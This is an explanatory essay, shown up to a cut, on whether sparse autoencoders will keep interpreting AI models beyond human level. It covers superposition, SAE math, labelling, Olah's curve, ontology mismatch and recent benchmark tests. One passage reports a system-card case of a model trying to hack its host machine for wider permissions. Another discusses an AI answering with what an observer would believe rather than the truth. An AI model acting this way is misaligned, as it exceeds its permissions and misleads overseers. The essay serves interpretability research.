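# Will sparse autoencoders and similar interpretability techniques keep working on AI models well beyond human level?

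## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and when does it count as working?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Training adjusts a large language model's numerical weights until it predicts text well. The developers do not write the rules the model uses to answer a question, and they do not understand why it works. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one of the main tools for finding out. An SAE is a small additional network that breaks the studied model's internal activity into parts that people can often name, such as "legal terms" or "apostrophes".

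Researchers hope to use these parts to check what a model is doing when its answers alone do not show it. An old expectation in the field is that such techniques will work until models reach about human level and then work less and less well, because stronger models will use concepts that people do not have. The researcher Chris Olah drew this expectation as a curve. Whether it is right depends a good deal on which of several meanings "working" and "human level" are given.

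### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small research model in which this list has 512 entries. You can picture each list as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. In some layers, the network's design gives individual entries a role of their own, and researchers call each of these entries a neuron.

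Reading a model would be fairly easy if every neuron responded to one thing. Some neurons do, such as those in image models that respond to curves facing a particular way. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Similarly, the brain's "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

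So researchers look for what they call features instead of neurons. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as the properties that people can understand, but rejected this because AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins) might discover a chemical structure that nobody understands at first. They settled on the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Their choice matters here because it allows for features that match no human concept. Three years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's open questions.

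The working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a vector in the space of activations, whose direction identifies the feature and whose length gives its strength. When several features are present, their vectors add up. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which models represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

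If every feature needed its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, a layer with 512 entries could hold at most 512 features. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than this by letting the directions overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colours. Suppose two neurons have to store three features, red, green and blue. Red can be the arrow (1, 0), green the arrow (−1/2, √3/2), about (−0.50, 0.87), and blue the arrow (−1/2, −√3/2), about (−0.50, −0.87). The arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far apart as three arrows in a plane can be.

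Two numbers can't represent every combination of three without loss, so some colours land on the same point. A dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, lands on (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with red at full strength and green and blue at two thirds each, lands there too, because green and blue cancel vertically and 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 leaves 1/3 horizontally. Nobody who sees only the two neurons can tell these colours apart. The ambiguity goes away if at most two of red, green and blue are ever present at once, because each point then corresponds to only one mixture. That restriction excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

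This condition is called sparsity, and real inputs seem to meet it well, because a given sentence is about very few of the things that a language model can represent. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn through training to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

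The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature looks like a faint trace of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own, which researchers call interference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues worked out how much interference a layer can tolerate in a simplified model where each feature is either on or off. With *d* neurons and *n* well-spread features, one can recover which features are on, with high probability, as long as the active features are chosen at random and their expected number is at most on the order of *d*/log *n*. For the most evenly spread arrangements, recovery is guaranteed for every possible combination only up to about √*d* active features, which is on the order of a hundred for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

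### From activation to reconstruction

An SAE is designed to undo the packing. It converts an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from *z*. The entries of *z* are called latents, and their number is the dictionary size. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one feature.

The encoder computes the latents, and the decoder turns them back into an activation. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

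z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of offsets, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Each row of *E* is a template, and multiplying the activation by it measures how well the two match. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent with a poor match is set to zero. Each column of *D* is a direction in the space of activations, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent and adds up the results.

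Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make a loss as small as possible over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The squared error term favors an accurate reconstruction. The other term, weighted by λ, penalizes the sum of the latents. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy its input through the latents in any jumbled form. The penalty favors describing each activation with a few well-chosen directions, and if the superposition hypothesis holds, the model's own features are good candidates. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction (Shu, Wu et al., 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

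The penalty also pushes every latent towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues therefore dropped it and used a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents and sets all others to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

Suppose an SAE for the colours has three latents whose decoder directions are the red, green and blue arrows, and its encoder uses the same arrows as templates. Suppose also that *c* is zero and every entry of *b* is −0.05. An input colour with green at 0.8 and red at 0.1 has the activation 0.8 × (−0.50, 0.87) + 0.1 × (1, 0), or about (−0.30, 0.69).

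| Latent | Match with the activation | After the offset | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Green | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Blue | −0.45 | −0.50 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the green arrow by 0.70 and returns (−0.35, 0.61). The squared distance from the original is 0.01. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, so the total loss is 0.08. TopK with *k* = 1 and no offset would keep the green value at 0.75 and reduce the squared distance to 0.0075.

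To judge such an error one needs a yardstick. Researchers compare it with the error of the laziest possible guess, which is to return the average activation x̄ every time:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The sums run over many activations. A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average. If the average in the colour example is (0, 0), guessing it gives a squared error of 0.57 on this one activation, and the explained variance is 1 − 0.01/0.57, or about 98%. The score is this high even though the input had some red in it and the red latent is inactive. A reconstruction can score very well and still lose a weak feature entirely, which is a problem if that is the feature somebody is looking for.

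Real SAEs do the same thing at a much larger scale. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. At that size, many latents tend to "die", meaning they stop responding to anything. In some of the team's experiments, up to 90% of latents died before countermeasures were added. The countermeasures reduced the share to 7% in the largest SAE.

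### How latents get their labels

Nothing in the training tells anyone what a latent stands for. The SAE delivers a numbered list of directions, and the naming comes afterwards.

To label a latent by hand, a researcher collects the passages in which it takes its highest values, reads them and writes down what they have in common. It also helps to compute which next words the latent's direction makes more likely. Shu and colleagues show a latent that responds to a passage on how cooking changes starch and whose direction favours the words "food", "foods" and "products", so the passage and the words suggest the same label.

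Nobody can do this for 16 million latents, so researchers use a language model instead. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues had introduced the same year. A language model reads samples of text along with the latent's values on them, and writes a short description of the latent. It then uses only that description to predict how strongly the latent will respond to each token in new samples. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

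GPT-4's labels for the first five latents in one early layer varied widely in quality. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a label about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no label. All of these labels sound plausible, so a reader couldn't tell which were better without the scores.

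### Four standards of working

People who disagree about whether SAEs work often have different tests in mind, and an SAE can pass one test and fail another. At least four are in use: whether the SAE reconstructs the model's activations faithfully, whether the labels predict when a latent fires and when it doesn't, whether interventions have the predicted effect, and whether the SAE is useful beyond what simpler methods offer.

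Faithful reconstruction is the easiest to measure. Besides explained variance, researchers use a substitution test, in which they replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the model is running and see how much worse its predictions become. The result depends heavily on how they score the damage. On a scale where wiping out the layer scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%, the SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. By Gao and colleagues' preferred measure, the altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove understanding, because an SAE of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own latent without finding any structure in them.

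A good label has to predict when a neuron will not fire as well as when it will. Leo Gao's favourite cautionary example comes from work by Bills and colleagues, in which the label "stop" got a high score for a neuron that fired only at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". Recall is the share of actual firings that a label predicts, and precision is the share of predicted firings that occur. Suppose that a text contains "stop" a hundred times, ten of them after "don't" or "can't". The label "stop" predicts all ten firings, for a recall of 100%, but it also predicts ninety that don't occur, for a precision of 10%. Anyone who reads only the passages where the neuron fires will miss the error, because "stop" appears in all of them.

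Gao and colleagues warn that this kind of error gets worse as SAEs grow, because latents in a larger dictionary respond to narrower things. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that looked like an apostrophe detector but missed many apostrophes, including those in "we'll" and "don't", which other latents detected. Checking precision also takes a lot of computation, since it means running predictions over a lot of text in which the latent is mostly inactive.

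"Don't stop" is an ordinary human idea, though. The label was wrong because the test was lax, and a better label was available. A label would also produce many false alarms if the latent's feature had no short description in human terms. Poor label scores on a strong model are therefore weak evidence of alien concepts until somebody has looked for a better label and failed to find one.

Interventions test whether a latent does anything. Since its direction lies in the same space as the activation, a researcher can add or subtract it and watch the output. Removing the apostrophe latent mainly made the model less likely to continue with "s", as one would expect from the label. Cunningham and colleagues also tried to change an answer. They gave the model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice hands a snack to somebody, where the natural completion is "Bob". They then ran a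 variant with another name in Bob's place, recorded the latents, and edited the original activation:

x′ = x + sum of (new value − old value) × direction

The sum covers only the latents the researchers chose to change, and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays as it was. Moving the model's output towards the variant's took fewer changes with SAE latents than with directions from principal component analysis, an older statistical method.

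Even a correct label for a latent may not let researchers predict what suppressing that latent will do. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells a case from the system card (the safety report) that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get wider permissions, and during these attempts latents with labels such as "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" were active. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, not less, apparently because recognising a risk was part of what held the model back. The labels may have correctly described what the latents responded to, but they didn't describe how the rest of the network used them.

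The most practical standard, and perhaps the harshest, is whether an SAE is more useful than simpler methods. The usual comparison is with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To make the crudest kind, a researcher might, for example, average the activations from many texts about cats and treat the result as the "cat direction". Probes take little compute, and according to Astral Codex Ten, SAEs have generally failed to beat simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection. But unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need anyone to choose a property beforehand or collect examples of it. This is its main advantage, and it would matter most if models come to use concepts that nobody has thought of, because no one could collect the examples to train a probe.

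### What "beyond human level" means

A model is beyond human level in a domain when it performs better than the best people in that domain. The domain has to be stated because the same model can be far ahead of people in one and behind them in another.

Current models are ahead of people at written persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change British participants' views on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen their own topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement. In a separate experiment with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional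 canvassers did.

The answer is less settled for exploring unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's strongest released model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September 2026 under the standard conditions that make companies' models directly comparable. The score measures how efficiently a model plays rather than the share of games it solves. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained at the benchmark's launch in March, the score for each level is the human baseline number of moves divided by the model's, squared, so a model that needs ten times as many moves earns 1%. Matching the baseline on every level would give 100%.

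So under these conditions Astra performed below ordinary people, since the testers came from the general public. With software that let the model carry its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%, and in one such run it needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. Whether a model is above or below human level can therefore depend on the software it runs with.

How a model surpasses people matters more for interpretability than the fact that it does. It may work faster than people, draw on more knowledge than any one person has, or use concepts that people lack.

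The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to have come from speed. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and pace, its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it fell to zero. The experiment did not look inside the models, but it gives no reason to suspect that they used a theory of persuasion people could not follow. Greater speed multiplies the activations someone would have to check but does not change the feature labels.

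Latents are harder to label when a model's knowledge is broad. A model may have latents for Hungarian tax law and for the chemistry of glazes, and no single person could judge both labels. But a different expert could judge each one, and a language model used as the labeller might be able to handle both.

Only concepts that people lack directly threaten human-readable labels, and some threaten them more than others. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total passed 12. The network used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The method was strange for the task, but mathematicians had known the concept for two centuries, so a label was easy to write once somebody recognised it. Predicting a protein's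 shape from its sequence is a more serious candidate, because people cannot do it unaided and so have no method of their own whose terms a label could borrow.

Even without a name for a latent, an SAE trained on such a system could still reconstruct the activations faithfully, and a researcher could still push the latent up or down and measure what changes. But there would be no short description that a person could use to predict when the latent will fire.

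## Why would sparse autoencoders fail beyond human level?

The expectation that interpretability will stop working beyond human level is older than SAEs for language models. Chris Olah drew his curve for a talk in about 2017, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warned that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

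### Olah's curve

The curve shows how interpretability changes as models get stronger. The simplest models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for example, each input has a single coefficient that shows how much it counts. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's explanation was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they use muddled approximations. Still stronger models can express those concepts and become easier to interpret again. Olah had noticed this in image classifiers, where InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the improvement to continue until about human level and then stop, as models moved on to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

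Olah expected the strongest models' concepts to stay well defined rather than become muddled again, but he thought people wouldn't share those concepts. Hubinger concluded that interpretability falls for these models because a human is doing the reading, and that a person with enough AI assistance might not see a fall.

Olah has since asked people not to take the graph too seriously. In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about the confusing middle of the curve, he called the graph a vague idea that may or may not be true. He described the observations behind it as neither rigorous nor systematic. He said that a model that goes from the pixels of a handwritten digit to an answer in one step is easy to understand, but adding one hidden layer makes it very hard. Large networks that scan the image for local patterns are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet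 is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. These observations all concern the dip and the rise, and he listed none for the fall beyond human level, which is the part that matters for the expectation about SAEs.

Olah was also unsure what caused the dip. The small models may have memorised their training examples, which seems to make features less readable, while AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from a larger and harder set of images. Or the stronger image models may have had less superposition. The two causes could also work together, because a feature that responds to one memorised example is very sparse and therefore easy to pack in with others. Or the pattern might be specific to vision models. He suspected a mixture, and thought superposition was the main factor in language models.

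The reason models become easier to read affects what we should expect beyond human level. If their concepts are getting closer to ours, we would expect readability to peak around human level and then fall. If they are memorising less or have less superposition, which SAEs are designed to undo, there is no reason for anything to change at human level.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, thought the curve was wrong for language models. Tiny image models are hard to read, but tiny transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) are fairly easy, and easier than large ones. The post's author replied that tiny transformers might belong to the easy stretch at the start, with current large models still in the dip. This reply is hard to refute because the curve has no units. Synthesis Blog, a company blog, puts current language models on the slope leading out of the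 dip, but reports in the same passage that models get much harder to interpret as they grow to the size of GPT-4. If both can be true at the same point on the curve, the curve is of little use for predicting how interpretable later models will be.

Many different sets of concepts may also predict the world about equally well, so a model could improve steadily from below human level to above it without its concepts ever coming close to ours. The curve would then have no peak at human level to fall from. It leaves out this possibility because its single axis for strength implies that every model passes through human concepts as it improves.

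Olah's curve was about interpreting networks in general, and the claim about SAEs extends it to a tool that came later. Theory doesn't settle whether the extension is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, still lists as an open question whether larger models become easier to interpret because their features specialise, or harder because their computations become more spread out.

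### From better predictions to a missing label

The argument that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would fail beyond human level is that a model may need categories people don't use in order to predict better than people can. If an SAE isolates such a category as a latent, nobody can label it, because labels consist of human concepts.

A made-up medical example shows when the first step holds. Suppose a hundred patients have the same diagnosis, and twenty of them will develop a complication. A doctor who knows only the diagnosis can't do better than to give every patient a 20% chance. If we count a complication as 1 and no complication as 0, and score each prediction by its squared distance from the outcome, the average error is:

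0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

Now suppose a model finds a pattern in the blood tests that splits the patients into two groups of fifty. Eighteen patients in one group will develop the complication, but only two in the other, so the model predicts 36% and 4%. Its average error is about 0.134. No prediction from the diagnosis alone can get below 0.16, so any model that does must be drawing a distinction within the diagnosis. The improvement equals the average squared gap between the finer predictions and the coarse one:

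0.16 − 0.1344 = (0.36 − 0.20)² = (0.04 − 0.20)² = 0.0256

But real doctors may do worse than the diagnosis allows. If they give every patient a 50% chance, their average error is 0.25, and a model that says 20% for everyone easily beats them without any new category. So a model's performance shows that it has new categories only if it beats the best that anyone could do with human concepts, and in most domains nobody knows where that limit is. The AI systems that out-argued elite debaters by writing more and faster were beyond human level, but nothing suggests that they had passed this limit.

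People can also combine the concepts they have. There is no word for "high potassium in a patient under forty who takes two blood pressure drugs", but any doctor can understand the phrase. People can describe almost any distinction in human terms if the description is long enough, so the important question is how long it has to be.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a student essay on a University of Chicago website, gives three reasons to expect AGI to use unfamiliar categories. First, there are many ways to divide up the world, and ours reflect human needs and human brains. Second, there may be more useful concepts than ours, especially for hard scientific questions. Third, the world may be very different from how we picture it, in which case a more accurate model would have concepts less like ours. The essay also notes that exotic concepts can take a lot of work to use, and you don't need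 quantum mechanics to work out where a cannonball will land. But advanced concepts can also make problems easier, as when a line of algebra replaces a page of arithmetic.

I'd expect usefulness and accuracy to matter more as models get stronger.

The number of possible ways to divide the world into concepts is no reason to expect sparse autoencoders to start failing at human level, because that number would make a weak model just as alien as a strong one.

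The second step is better supported. SAE training doesn't use human concepts, so an unfamiliar feature should be no harder to isolate than a familiar one of the same strength and rarity. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are best at discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones. If the medical model stores its blood-test pattern as a direction, an SAE with enough latents has a fair chance of finding it.

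*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) defines interpreting an AI system as explaining what it does in terms people can understand. By this definition, a latent that nobody can label remains uninterpreted, however well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

### Unnamed, learnable and out of reach

There are at least three reasons why a latent might have no label, and they differ a lot in how serious they are.

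The concept may simply have no name, though people can describe it in a sentence once they see examples. One case is the neuron that fired on phrases such as "don't stop". Describing it correctly took some care, but nobody had to learn anything new.

Other concepts are learnable with effort. In the student essay, a modern physicist arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and tries to explain how they work. No sentence in the language of the time would have conveyed what a voltage is. But people then had much the same brains as people now, and teenagers today learn about voltage at school.

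People can't understand a concept if every description of it is too long for them to use. Suppose a latent fires when a weighted sum of five thousand measurements passes a threshold, and the weights follow no pattern. You could print the rule, but you would need a computer to predict whether the latent will fire on a new case.

Only concepts that are out of human reach would make labelling impossible. Concepts that merely lack a name make it a little harder, and concepts that people must first learn make it slow. That delay could still be decisive. If 1% of the 16 million latents in the SAE for GPT-4 each took an expert a month to learn, the work would take one expert more than 13,000 years. Concepts often come in families, so the later ones would go faster, but people may still not have learned a concept by the time it matters.

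People can also change their vocabulary, so labels aren't limited to words that exist today. Chalmers thinks that even "belief" and "desire" may prove too crude for explaining AI systems, and that researchers may have to design more precise categories over time.

### When the categories don't translate

The best-known account of how a model's categories could differ from ours comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. If the AI correctly predicts the faked picture, it must in some sense represent the tampering, which the owners would want to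 know about.

Sometimes the translation is easy even though the categories differ. Suppose the AI has a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while the owners think of the diamond as being in the vault, in the robber's bag or out of the country. A short program can search the points for the diamond and report which of these is true. An SAE for this AI might have latents that are all easy to label, such as "diamond at this point", but none for "the diamond is gone", so somebody would have to write the program.

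An ontology mismatch occurs when an AI's categories don't translate directly into people's. Christiano and colleagues take their first examples from physics. People might think in solid objects while an AI thinks in atoms, or in today's particle physics while an AI thinks in vibrating strings. They consider these examples useful for illustration but unlikely in practice. Atoms would also be fairly easy to label, since people already have the concept. It would be harder to work out from billions of atoms how many people are in the room.

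An AI could also use concepts at a higher level than ours. For example, it might make long-term predictions about society from principles that don't refer to what any individual believes or wants. Economists already predict inflation without modelling each shopper, and students learn to follow their reasoning. People could well learn the AI's principles too, though perhaps not quickly.

Christiano and colleagues worried most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the AI's categories are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and people might not recognise them as abstractions at all. They pointed to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but could not recognise many others. They thought it possible that these models mostly used human concepts that nobody had found yet, but also that models would become less comprehensible as they reached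 and passed human abilities.

A messy mismatch would be worse for SAEs than the crisp alien concepts Olah had in mind, because an SAE can isolate a crisp concept even if nobody can label it. If the model doesn't work with separate concepts, the SAE will still return a list of latents, but the divisions between them may come from the SAE's training rather than from the model. This failure is hard to recognise. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the lack of a clean latent doesn't prove that the model lacks a meaningful variable, because the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, data, penalty or dictionary size. There is also no general theorem showing that the latents an SAE finds are the model's one true set of categories.

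None of this shows that ontology mismatch is likely. Christiano and colleagues were looking for the worst case, so they counted a method as a failure if they could think of any plausible situation in which it breaks.

They also saw some reason for hope. Suppose aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code and a computer that can run it. Working out the simulation's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch the simulation run and look for the parts that correspond to familiar things, and the right correspondence might "click into place" within a few years. An SAE offers a similar advantage for concepts that people can learn, because researchers can look at as many examples of a latent as they like and change its value to see what happens.

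But Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with this, because they couldn't say how people would recognise a correct correspondence. They also worried about the compute required. A future version of AlphaFold that only predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than a model that can explain why a particular protein folds that way. If so, even when people could learn a model's concepts, models will acquire them faster than people can.

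### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The main reply to these arguments is that the world limits how strange a model's concepts can be. Dogs have so much in common that almost any learner would benefit from grouping them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that this holds generally, so very different minds will converge on largely the same high-level concepts.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has done much to develop the hypothesis, thinks it explains most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that the contents of GPT-3 were very likely "incredibly alien" and wouldn't translate well into human thinking. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth writes that if this were right, interpretability would at best consist of weak rules of thumb that don't generalise,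 better methods wouldn't fix this, and the problem would get worse as AI systems became more powerful. He gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10–20% chance of being right, and expects instead that most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into the terms a strong AI uses.

Wentworth's hypothesis is that human concepts translate into the model's terms, which would help anyone who wants to give an AI instructions. Labeling SAE latents requires the reverse, that the model's features translate into human terms. If a model had every concept that people have and a million others, Wentworth's hypothesis would be true of it, but most of its latents could still be impossible to label.

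The hypothesis indirectly suggests that people could learn many of a strong model's new concepts. If the model finds a concept because the structure of the world makes it useful, then people should find it useful too once they understand it, as they did with electrons. This isn't guaranteed, since a category can be useful to a model with an enormous memory but not to a person.

Yudkowsky's position in 2024 was more moderate than the 2022 quote. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he said he expected some overlap in concepts used only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things. He expected the largest differences in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether something is easy to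 understand depends on who is looking at it, unlike whether it is an apple. An AI might have no general notion of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them.

If this is right, SAEs would work best on the concepts people least need to find. Somebody checking an AI for dangerous plans cares less about its concept of an electron than about what it is trying to do and which obstacles it sees, and Yudkowsky expects the concepts it uses for those to differ from ours. But his example also shows that people can describe an alien concept, since he described the seven-method category in one sentence. If an SAE found a latent for that category, his sentence would be a reasonable start for a label.

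The student essay predicts no fall in readability for everyday concepts such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. It predicts a fall for theoretical concepts in physics and mathematics, and for specialised ones that are useful only within some activity, like "pawn" in chess. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky on physics, but both views can be right, for different parts of the field. An AI that predicts chemical reactions will probably have a concept like our electron, because that concept works. Where human theories fail or don't exist yet, the AI's concepts have no human ones to overlap with.

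Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later and agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way people do. But he said an AI that has to predict people might still need the concept of what humans find easy to understand, even if it never applies that concept to itself. He also didn't think reflective concepts would matter much for the first uses he has in mind for a strong AI, mostly in hard science and engineering. That may be true, but it is less reassuring for somebody who wants to know what the AI is planning, since its plans depend on the concepts it applies to itself.

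### Human text and reinforcement learning

Language models have an additional reason to acquire human concepts, since they learn from text that people wrote. It's hard to predict the next line of a widow's letter without some representation of grief. Another commenter on Wentworth's post extended this to values that people describe badly. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps you predict the mistakes students will make. Similarly, a model may better predict people's clumsy attempts to say what they care about if it represents what they mean.

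This is a strong argument that language models will have human concepts, and it should hold for more capable models too, as long as they still predict people. But like the natural abstraction hypothesis, it doesn't rule out that a model also has non-human concepts. A model can have a readable concept of grief and use something unreadable to predict how a protein folds. An SAE would then find both kinds of latents, and a researcher who checked only a sample of the readable ones would overestimate how readable the model is.

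Human concepts in a model can also mislead. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways an AI could answer questions about a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. It could translate what it knows about the vault into human terms, or it could work out what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but the answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera in a way no person would notice.

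The same can happen with a label. Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires whenever the diamond is safe in the vault. A researcher tests the label "the diamond is safe" on thousands of videos, and it predicts the latent perfectly. But if people can judge all these videos correctly, the test can't distinguish this label from "a person watching would believe the diamond is safe". Chalmers makes the related point that concepts alone aren't enough, since a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

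Intervening on the latent might show whether it stands for the diamond itself or for what an observer believes about it. If it stands for the diamond, changing it should change what the model predicts a jeweller will find on opening the case. If it stands for the observer's belief, changing it should mainly affect predictions about what the observer says. This test works only if the model makes some other prediction that depends on the truth and researchers think to look for it.

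The human-text reply is also weaker for models whose training includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, the reward depends on whether the program passes, not on whether the model used steps a programmer would recognise. Human concepts directly lower a model's error when it learns to predict text, but when it learns from results, they survive only if they help it get those results. Reinforcement learning also mainly shapes what the model does, and Yudkowsky expects concepts about action to be among those that differ from ours.

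On the other hand, developers usually start reinforcement learning from a model that has already learned from human text. Recombining existing concepts may be easier than building new ones, and a short period of reinforcement learning may mostly change when the model uses the concepts it already has. Many tasks also involve people, and a model rewarded for helping customers still has to predict what they want. The effect therefore probably depends on the task and on how long training lasts. New concepts will probably appear first in tasks where a computer can check the results and no person has to follow the steps.

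The reply that models share human concepts because they trained on human text does not apply to a system that learned a game only by playing against itself. Any concepts it shares with human players must come from the game.

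## How well do sparse autoencoders work on current models?

Anyone who expects sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to stop working on models beyond human level assumes that they work today. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested this on small, publicly downloadable language models, most with 70 million to 9 billion weights. The SAEs did worse than many researchers had hoped on all four standards: reconstruction, labels, interventions and usefulness.

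### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's latents with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got around this by building artificial activations from features they invented. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features. To make each activation, they picked about 20 features at random, gave each a random strength and added them together. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the data. For each true feature, they found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for directions that are the same and 0 for perpendicular ones.

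In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. Four SAE designs each reached an explained variance of about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9%.

Part of the explanation is that common features count for more than rare ones. The frequencies in this test were spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common share *q* of the features accounts for about this share of all appearances:

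1 − 10^(−4.3*q*)

For *q* = 0.09, this is about 59%, so an SAE that found only the most common 9% of features could account for more than half of the variation. The SAEs found mostly common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

But frequency can't be the whole explanation. When Korznikov's team made all 3,200 features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 features.

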